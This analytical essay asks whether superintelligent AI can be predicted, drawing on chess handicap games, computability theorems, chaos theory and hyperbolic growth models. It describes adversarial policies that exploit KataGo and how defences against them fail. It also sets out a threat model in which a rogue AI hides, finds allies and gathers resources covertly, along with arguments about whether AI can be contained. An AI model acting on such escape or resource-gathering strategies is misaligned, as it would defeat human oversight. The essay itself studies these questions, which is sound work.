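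### Taking pieces from the stronger player

The Elo formula assumes that both sides start level. When chess players of very different strength want a close game, the stronger one often gives "odds" by starting without some pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used this custom to ask how much material would make up for a huge gap in skill. titotal, who estimated their own rating at about 1100, played against Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. With equal material, the Elo formula gives the weaker player a chance of about 1 in 1.3 million.

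The essay invites readers to guess the results before reading on, and one reader later posted their guesses in a comment.

| Stockfish starts without | One reader's forecast of titotal's win rate | titotal's actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 1% | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 0.2% | about 50% |
| A rook | 0.1% | about 2% |

Some of these win rates rest on very few games. titotal played ten with queen odds and describes only four with two bishops. At rook odds, titotal took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. Even so, the reader's forecast for queen odds was far too low. The reader said they had expected titotal to play as usual, but titotal had adapted to the handicap by planning to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every chance. By the usual piece values, titotal began with 39 points against 30. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, the count would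 be 27 to 18, so the nine-point lead would have grown from 30 per cent to 50 per cent.

Stockfish was also a poor choice of opponent for this test, as several commenters argued when the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so it sets few of the traps that a perfect player would avoid but a player rated 1100 would fall into. The commenters concluded that titotal's results showed only the minimum a superhuman player could achieve without its queen.

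They were right. Several developers working independently of the main Leela Chess Zero project have since adapted that chess program to play at a disadvantage. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person now needs to be nearly as good as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against the version that starts without a queen. In the tournament, strong players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money as an incentive. The program started without a rook in 31 games, of which it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

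Even Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best chess players in the world, misjudged the effect of a handicap. He lost a match of fast games 14 to 2 when the program started without a knight, and he expected a rook handicap to help him much more. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura also lost the match with the rook handicap, 9.5 to 4.5, and was surprised.

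Thinking time is also a resource. When the program gave up a rook, its performance rating was 2909 in fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. A gap of nearly 600 points would give the stronger of two players an expected score of about 0.97. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a later challenge in which the program gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters played it in games of about three minutes a side, and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Kaufman expects the program to do noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock.

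The forecasters with a record of games played under the same handicap did best. By December 2025 the adapted versions of Leela had played more than a million games. From results like those in Jerusalem, Kaufman could estimate that a slow match at rook odds would be even for a human rated about 2400, and one at knight odds for a human rated about 2600. He can make these usable forecasts of the result without knowing how the program will play any particular game.

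### A bad player that beats a superhuman one

In Go, a much weaker player has beaten a superhuman program without any handicap. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary trained only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. It then won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo running at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which they estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. It also won 72 per cent of 50 games in which KataGo used ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

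The adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by coaxing KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and remains confident of winning long after the game is beyond saving. Although KataGo is a superhuman player, it typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of each game it lost this way, often until one move before it lost the stones.

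This result violates the Elo formula's assumption that every player fits on a single scale. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, so on that scale the adversary should have almost no chance against KataGo. But a rating only summarises how a player has done against its usual opponents, and nobody had played KataGo like this before.

The adversary could also predict KataGo's replies, though it was much worse at Go, because Wang and colleagues let it query KataGo's neural network without limit. Vinge's Principle excludes this kind of machine aid. Once the weakness was known, people could exploit it without such help. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that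 advantage would almost never lose to any opponent.

Attempts to repair KataGo have had limited success. In December 2022 its developer began including ring positions in its training, and the updated version learned to beat the original adversary every time. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained the adversary further, which raised its win rate against a version with this defence from zero to 92 per cent. A newer adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo running at 65,536 search steps per move.

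Tseng and colleagues tested two more defences at the same setting. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds, and the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the kind of neural network that KataGo uses. The new program lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary trained against it. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines the two kinds and significantly lowers the original adversary's success rate from an average of 70.44 per cent. Tseng and colleagues call such a hybrid more robust but still vulnerable.

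The defences do make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81 per cent of its games against the program from the nine-round experiment when that program used 512 search steps per move, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096.

"KataGo will win" is a safe forecast against anyone who plays ordinary Go, but a bad one against someone who has searched for its weaknesses. That should make people less certain that a more intelligent side always wins, but it is only modestly reassuring for the weaker side. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the flaw before they did. They found it by playing enormous numbers of practice games against a copy that did not learn from its defeats. People might not have such a copy of a superintelligence, or be able to recover from a single loss to the real one.

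### How far the comparison goes

Deep Blue's programmers could forecast a win because they had chosen its goal. If people do not know an AI system's goal, they learn very little about what will happen from the prediction that it will achieve that goal. Even choosing the goal may not be enough, since Dharna and colleagues give many examples of systems that earned a high score in ways their designers had neither intended nor foreseen. Forecasters can still predict something about a system with an unknown goal if the instrumental convergence thesis is true. This is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources.

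A chess game also has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a machine at a disadvantage in the real world could hide, find allies or gather resources in secret until it was ready. A fast machine also would not have to wait its turn. titotal agrees that secrecy, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side, but notes that if people caught a rogue AI early, their advantage in resources might be worth far more than a queen. We can't tell from the chess results which of these would matter more.

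The commenters also disagreed about whether intelligence matters more in the world than in chess. One argued that intelligence beyond a low threshold makes no difference in noughts and crosses, helps a good deal in chess, and presumably helps far more in the world, where many more actions are possible. Another replied that chance plays such a large part in real events that the cleverer side might come out ahead only on average, over a long time. For example, a brilliant meteorologist would find it hard to beat anyone else at guessing the weather on a single day a year from now. Both arguments are plausible, and they suggest that a superintelligence would have a large advantage in tasks that reward careful planning but a small one in tasks decided by luck.

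Games also end with a clear result, and players can then start another, which is how Kaufman could correct his estimates. Nobody will have a million earlier transitions to superintelligence to learn from, so any confidence about the outcome would have to come from argument and from studying weaker systems.

The games show that being able to predict a result doesn't mean being able to control it. A club player who faces Stockfish on equal terms can predict the loss before the first move but can't prevent it. The prediction is reliable because it holds whatever the player does. The player could change the result only before the game, by asking that Stockfish start without its queen or by declining to play.

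## What theorems and physics say about limits on prediction

Results from games show how well people have predicted stronger players so far, but somebody might find a better method. Some writers claim that no method could predict a superintelligence. They usually cite theorems about what one computer program can compute about another. Physics sets a different kind of limit, on forecasts of unstable systems such as the weather.

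### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten finishes, while one that prints the same word again and again does not. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell correctly, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. The proof supposes that such a checker exists and derives a contradiction:

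1. The checker takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always answers correctly, either "finishes" or "runs forever".
2. A programmer uses the checker to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out what that program does when its input is its own text.
3. If the answer is "finishes", Contrary loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary finishes at once.
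4. The programmer runs Contrary on its own text. If the checker's answer is "finishes", Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary finishes. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Mathematicians call such a problem *undecidable*, which means that no single method gives the right answer to every case in a finite time.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same is true of almost any question about what programs do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print the word "fire". To test whether some program T finishes, we could write a new program that runs T silently and then prints "fire". The new program prints the word only if T finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

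Rice's theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not properties of the program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Concerns about software are usually about its behaviour, and *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes that automated code review, or a test of whether an AI behaves as intended, can never give a total guarantee.

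### Deciding whether a program will do harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to dangerous machines in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a checker called Harm, which would take any program and any input, including a description of the state of the world, and decide whether running the program would harm humans.

The proof then uses a program called HaltHarm, which first runs some program T on an input I in isolation, where T can't hurt anybody. If T finishes, HaltHarm runs a routine that harms people. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if and only if T finishes, so a Harm checker would solve the halting problem for every T and I. That is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

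To apply this theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no single algorithm can decide in every case whether to let such a machine run. Their title claims much more. They note in their glossary that the halting problem means only that any given method will fail in some cases, not that every program is unpredictable.

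The proof does not depend on intelligence. HaltHarm could be a few lines long, and T could be a simple search for a number with some odd property. The theorem applied equally to the first computer connected to a dangerous machine. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that opening a phone app will not start a nuclear war, and are reasonably confident it won't. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. They may well be right, but they also say that computability theory cannot settle the question.

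The theorem also doesn't match what forecasters do. It concerns what a program will ever do, while forecasts usually come with a date. That makes them closer to an easier question, such as whether HaltHarm does harm within its first billion steps. This is decidable, because one can run T in isolation for a billion steps and see whether it halts. But the theorem also assumes that the forecaster has the program's full text and a complete description of the world. Nobody has that, and in practice this is a much bigger obstacle than undecidability.

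Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that people might not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is another property that some programs have and others lack. This stretches Rice's theorem too far. No universal test of chess skill exists either, but people learned that Deep Blue was better than Kasparov by having them play.

Researchers still use these theorems to argue for broad limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the undecidability of harm as one reason to doubt that anyone can verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further and infer from the halting problem that any sufficiently powerful model "will exhibit irreducible and unpredictable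 behavior". Behaviour is irreducible if nobody can work it out faster than by running the system. The halting problem alone does not support this inference, because a system that can run any program might only ever run predictable ones.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof specifically about greater intelligence. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. He starts by supposing that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so he concludes that nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

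This is the reasoning behind Vinge's Principle, which Yampolskiy cites. Both rule out only predicting every decision unaided. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. He also cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In some of them, nobody can work out the state of each cell without running the whole grid, but the large-scale pattern follows simpler rules that people can use to forecast it.

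He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That doesn't follow from the proof. No human can predict all of Stockfish's moves, but a programmer could prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move if the program checks each move against the rules before playing it. To guarantee safety, we only have to rule out the bad actions, without predicting which of the others the system will choose.

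### Programs that people can check

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the mathematics of Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem but objects to what people had inferred from it. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but engineers study particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Researchers have also proved that an entire operating system meets its specification. CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, because its designers could build it not to.

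A checker can also avoid the contradiction if it can answer "don't know". A checker that always gave this answer would be useless, but programmers have built tools that give it rarely enough to be worth using. Some of these tools can prove that the software controlling a computer's devices will always finish its task. A cautious operator could refuse to run any program that got a "don't know", which would block HaltHarm along with some harmless programs.

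The best example of how far such methods can go comes from the *busy beaver* problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues had used to show how hard prediction is. The problem is to find how long a very simple computer with only *n* internal states and a blank memory can run before it stops. No method can solve this for every *n*. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved.

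Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, resolved them all. They had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops, and found that the longest run that does stop takes 47,176,870 steps. They had no universal checker, so they wrote many partial ones, each of which works on a large family of machines, and proved separately that the last 13 machines never stop. One of those 13 behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it.

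The difficulty returns at only six states, though. Blanchard and colleagues describe machines of this size for which nobody had been able to decide whether they stop, and they believe the problem is mathematically hard. Other researchers have built a machine with 744 states that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false, so deciding whether it stops would settle the conjecture. A machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that nobody can prove this from the axioms.

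So the behavior of some particular programs can't be proved, and CSER's reply needs that qualification. CSER also says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is true of the 748-state machine, but nobody designed the hard six-state ones. People found them by going through all the small machines one by one. A program that wasn't designed to be checked, like most neural networks, may be hard to check even if nobody intended it to be.

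This is an argument for building programs that people can check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that no method can decide for every AI whether it is aligned. They propose starting from a finite set of components and operations that people have proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. People could build infinitely many different systems this way, all proved safe.

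*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, describes a simple way to guarantee that an AI system gives only acceptable outputs. A "judge" program checks each output and replaces any that fail with a harmless default answer. This works for any AI that is certain to finish computing its answer. An AI that runs in a loop and determines when to stop may never finish, so the method adds a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps. The guarantee is only as good as the judge's definition of an acceptable output, and the paper identifies writing this definition as the main practical difficulty.

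Gumbau Mezquita objects that such guarantees will not last. He grants that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though the check could take impossibly long. But he proves that if a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

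His theorem is sound, since it is Rice's theorem applied to rewriting, but his conclusion is too strong. A chess program could rewrite its strategy every night but always keep the routine that checks each move against the rules. We could then prove once and for all that it will never make an illegal move. The theorem only covers ways of rewriting that break the property for at least one program, and this one doesn't break it for any. Whether anyone could define harm to humans as exactly as the rules of chess define an illegal move is a much harder question about human values, which no theorem about programs can answer.

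### How errors grow

Turing and Rice gave their imaginary forecaster exact information. Real measurements are never exact, and in some physical systems a small error at the start grows until the forecast is worthless. If the error grows exponentially, like a debt at compound interest, the prediction horizon is

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

T is how far ahead the forecast stays good enough to use. δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, and ln is the natural logarithm. λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow. An error of δ grows to δe^(λt) after a time t, and setting this equal to Δ and solving for t gives the formula for T.

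Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If a forecaster starts with an error of 1 per cent and gives up when it reaches 100 per cent, the horizon is (ln 100)/0.35, or about 13 days. With instruments a thousand times better, the starting error would be 0.001 per cent and the horizon about 33 days. Each thousandfold improvement adds only about 20 days.

This kind of horizon moves forward with the forecaster. On 1 March, someone with a 13-day horizon can forecast as far as 14 March. If they measure the weather again on 10 March, they can forecast as far as 23 March. Every date eventually comes within range. Nothing in the formula produces a barrier like Vinge's opaque wall, which stays at one event and which nobody can see past from any earlier time.

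*Predictability*, a review of the physics, calls the formula "too naive" for realistic systems, partly because it uses an average rate of error growth and assumes that errors are extremely small. In the atmosphere, the smallest errors may grow fastest, in which case each improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added four days and each later one added half as much as the one before it, even an endless series would add no more than eight days.

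*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) reports estimates of 7 to about 14 days for the ultimate limit of weather forecasts. These may be too low. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes "hindcasts", or forecasts of weather that has already happened, that were accurate to at least 33 days ahead after machine learning was used to adjust the starting conditions. This shows that starting conditions good enough for a month-long forecast exist, but not that a forecaster could find them before the month was over. Even if two weeks is a firm limit, it is measured from the present, so the weather on any given date becomes easier to predict as the date approaches.

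The horizon also varies enormously between systems. The Solar System is chaotic too, but prediction errors grow so slowly that astronomers can calculate the planets' orbits tens of millions of years ahead. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026) reports a horizon of about three days for peak electricity demand in Tunisia, and says it gets shorter as more people use electricity for cooling. No forecasting model can prevent this shortening, because the system itself has changed.

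A singularity could change human affairs in a similar way. If machines made events unfold ten times as fast, and errors grew ten times as fast with them, λ would be ten times as large and a horizon of 13 days would shrink to about 32 hours. This would badly disrupt forecasting. But the cause would be the speed of events, and people who think more slowly than the machines could have the same effect by doing more at once.

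### Maxwell's singular points

In his February 1873 *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell asked whether progress in physics favoured determinism, the view that earlier conditions fix everything that happens. He called a system unstable if an infinitely small change in its present state can make a finite difference to its later state. Since people know the present only approximately, they cannot predict what an unstable system will do.

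Maxwell called the places where this happens "singular points". His examples include a frost-loosened rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest, and a "little word which sets the world a fighting". In each case, a tiny push can release energy stored in the system, and the size of the push bears no relation to the size of the result. These points are unrelated to the mathematical singularities at which a quantity becomes infinite.

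Maxwell argued that singular points are isolated and take up hardly any of a person's life, so they do not make people unpredictable in general. We can therefore use statistics to predict how crowds will behave, and we can predict individuals when they act from settled character. Similarly, weather forecasters cannot say whether it will rain in Manchester on a given afternoon next July, but they can say that July will be warmer than January.

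He also thought that people have the most influence at exactly the points where prediction fails. All great human achievements, he wrote, "depend on taking advantage of these singular states when they occur". Someone who wants to use a singular point has to know what their push will do, which can be possible even when they can't predict what would happen without it. A hiker cannot tell which way a balanced rock will fall if nobody touches it, but can be quite sure which way it will fall if they push it. Once the rock is rolling, nobody can stop it, even though it is easy to see where it will land.

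With Maxwell's rock, people lose their influence just as the outcome becomes predictable, whereas in the usual story about the singularity, foresight and control disappear together. The difference is only modestly encouraging, because other causes can determine what happens at a singular point just as people can. Maxwell's list also includes the spore that blights a potato crop, and a person who fails to notice the rock has no influence over it.

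Transpolitica quotes Maxwell's essay in defining the technological singularity, and concludes that people need to act before events pass beyond human influence. That is good advice if the approach to superintelligence is a singular point, but Maxwell's essay gives no reason to think it is one. He expected singular points throughout ordinary life, and most of his examples could have happened in any century.

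Maxwell also described what people can do about an instability they don't understand. Chemists in 1873 knew little about what makes gun-cotton, an explosive, go off. They were less interested in predicting when it would explode than in finding a kind that had never exploded, even after small irregularities in how people made and stored it. Melo and colleagues propose a similar approach to AI. They would rather build a system that is easy to predict than get better at predicting one that isn't.

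### Why none of this marks a threshold

Maxwell's essay suggests that greater minds would be harder to predict, because he wrote that beings of higher rank have more singular points. By that rule, a superintelligence would be less predictable than a person, just as a person is less predictable than an oyster. The rule has no special threshold at the human level.

Rice's theorem, like Popper's argument about future knowledge, applies at every date, to the programs of 1953 as much as to a superintelligence. The difficulty it describes doesn't depend on how intelligent a program is. Mathematicians may never work out what a certain six-state machine will do, though it has no intelligence, while a brilliant chess program can be proved never to make an illegal move. Yampolskiy's proof does depend on a gap in intelligence, but it works just as well for the gap between a chess grandmaster and a club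 player as for the gap between a superintelligence and a human. The instability that limits weather forecasts existed before any mind did. The claim that prediction will fail at the arrival of superhuman intelligence in particular needs other evidence, such as evidence about how fast progress will be by then.

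## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

For centuries, world population and economic output grew faster the larger they became. A curve fitted to such growth can rise to infinity on a definite date, which is a mathematical singularity. Models of an intelligence explosion often use the same kind of curve. In 1960, three researchers used such a curve to forecast that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, so we can check the forecast and what its infinity meant.

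### How a growth law produces an infinity

Ordinary compound growth never reaches infinity. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) gives the example of bacteria, which double every few hours when they have warmth and unlimited food. The doubling time stays the same however many there are, so if N is their number and r their growth rate, dN/dt = rN. N eventually exceeds any given number, but it is finite on every date.

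Suppose instead that the growth rate rises in proportion to N, so that a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The law is then

dN/dt = kN².

The easiest way to solve it is to look at 1/N, which changes at the rate −(1/N²)(dN/dt) = −k. This is a constant, so a graph of 1/N is a straight line sloping downwards. The line reaches zero on some date t₀, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Writing C for 1/k, the solution is

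N = C/(t₀ − t).

This is *hyperbolic* growth. N doubles each time the time left before t₀ halves, so if 64 years remain, the next three doublings take 32, 16 and 8 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because each is shorter than the last. They don't have to shrink by half. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the total is

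12 + 8.4 + 5.88 + … = 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

The first ten doublings, which multiply the quantity about a thousandfold, take nearly 39 months, and all the others fit into the last five weeks. Any ratio below 1 makes the quantity reach infinity on a particular date, as long as the ratio holds forever. A ratio of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and a ratio above 1 makes growth slow down.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

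Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published their forecast in *Science* under the title *Doomsday*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people might be different because they communicate. They can form coalitions against nature instead of competing with one another, so a larger population might live better and grow faster.

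To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and let the data determine how strongly growth depended on size. The best fit, with t in years, was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple law above. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way, so naming a particular Friday was a joke. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was von Foerster's birthday.

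According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, but the paper's highest estimate for the age of the universe is 24 billion years. So the formula also has obvious limits in the distant past, where, the paper notes, the assumption about communication loses its meaning.

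The table compares the formula with the actual population in the middle of four years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

The forecast did well for three decades and, if anything, was too low. Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up paper titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms finds, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. After that, the curve rose much faster than the actual population. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

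Someone watching only the number of people would have trusted the formula into the 1990s, but could have seen it failing more than ten years sooner by watching the growth rate. The actual rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as the economist David Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The formula's growth rate is 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which passes 2.1 per cent around 1980 and exceeds 15 per cent by 2020.

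The error range on the date extends to 2032, but the forecast is still wrong. Moving t₀ to 2032 and keeping the other constants the same gives about 21 billion people for 2023.

Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. When the paper appeared, *TIME* reported that he was using the equation to get attention, and the paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia". He and his colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level much as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would have meant cutting the average family to just over two children. The complexity researcher Luis Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to use a fixed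 model to project the future of a system that can regulate itself.

Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This criticism fits the equation, but the paper ends by urging people to have fewer children. Birth rates did fall, though no world authority set a target for them.

### When the pattern ended

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) uses estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that the hyperbolic law fits only the period from 1700 to 2000. Population growth was already accelerating before then, but around 1700 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. On a graph of 1/N, the data for this period lie close to a straight line that would reach zero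 in 2030, not far from the 1960 forecast. After 2000, the points rise above the line.

He then alters the law so that the line never reaches zero:

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²).

Long before t₀, the extra term τ² has little effect. Close to t₀ it dominates, and the curve peaks at C/τ instead of reaching infinity. Yakovenko's best fit has τ = 32 years and a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030.

Yakovenko's explanation is that the human lifespan limited how fast the population could grow. In hyperbolic growth, the time a population would take to grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its current rate equals the number of years left before t₀, so a century before t₀ it is 100 years. Yakovenko argues that this time cannot become much shorter than a lifetime, and his fitted curve gives a minimum of 64 years.

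But the growth rate of 2.1 per cent in 1968 corresponds to about 48 years, well below that minimum. A lifetime may set some limit on growth, but the more direct reason population growth slowed is that people had fewer children. The predicted peak also looks wrong. There were 8.06 billion people in 2023, and at growth of around 0.9 per cent a year the total would pass 8.23 billion by 2026. Yakovenko reports that the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s, and he acknowledges that his own date could be a decade or two early.

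*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the break earlier. It finds that the 1960 law best describes the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution, and that a different pattern took over in the last six decades. The two dates are compatible because this analysis tracks the relative growth rate, which began to fall in the late 1960s, while Yakovenko looks mainly at the number of people.

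### Twelve thousand years of economic output

Roodman applied a similar law to gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. His preferred series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on about $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figures are guesses informed by evidence such as ancient censuses. Without its random part, his law for output Y is

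dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY.

Here s measures how strongly output adds to its own growth, and δ allows for wear and loss. B measures how much faster a larger economy grows. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, the first term is the population law of the last section with output in place of people. Roodman estimates B at 0.55. If we ignore δ, each doubling of output multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.68 times as long as the one before, close to the 0.7 in the earlier example.

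*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) adds a random shock to growth at every moment, a technique that economists developed for share prices. A plague or a late invention can then alter everything that follows. Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from the same starting point, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

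Roodman had hoped that randomness would make reaching infinity possible but not inevitable. In the fitted model, starting from 2019, the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median year for reaching it is 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way.

The law also has some basis in economic theory. Doubling a factory's output takes a second factory, but everybody can use the same idea at once. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If all four double, the first three alone double output and the better technology doubles it again, so output is 4. With four times as much to invest, each of the four can now grow by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. All four have then tripled, so output rises ninefold to 36. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming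 that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does.

The date is much less secure than the general pattern. On the fitted curve, ignoring the shocks, output should have been growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. It had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7 per cent a year. Roodman's own tests show the same weakness. When he fits the model only to earlier data, actual output is surprisingly high during the Industrial Revolution and surprisingly low in recent decades. By 1980, a similar lag behind the curve had shown that the population formula was failing.

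The projected date also depends on the data. If Roodman stops his data in 2000, the median year is 2031, and with another economist's estimates of past output it is 2022, which has already passed. Adding 19 more years of data delays the 2031 date by 16 years, to 2047.

A different curve can describe the same history without reaching infinity. In 2000, Robin Hanson, who had organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, modelled world output as a series of exponential modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. Farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming, and each new mode grew much faster than the last. Hanson projected another mode that would double output within days. As Roodman points out, an endless cascade of such modes would still lead to a singularity, whereas a single new mode would not, though it would transform the world just as thoroughly. We cannot tell from the historical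 data which is right, because they contain so few changes of mode.

Roodman doesn't believe in the infinity either. He thinks it shows that the model leaves out something that starts to matter as growth speeds up. New ideas take time to spread, for example, and production needs energy and raw materials. When he adds natural resources that production uses up to the model, the simulated economy takes off and then collapses.

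He concludes that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up, crash or do both in turn, with AI the most plausible cause of another surge. This is a reasonable reading of a model in which growth feeds on itself. But he also grants that the slower growth of recent decades might be permanent, in which case the feedback that makes the model unstable has weakened.

### Do returns to research diminish?

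Population growth stopped accelerating because people chose smaller families. AI systems that do research need not face a similar limit, because their owners can run as many copies as they have chips for. Whether AI progress accelerates would then depend largely on how much each round of research achieves.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops in which AI could improve AI, by writing better software, designing better chips, or building more chips with the help of robots. Progress in any loop accelerates if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Let r be the number of times output doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If machines do all the research, and their research effort per month grows in proportion to output, each doubling of output takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

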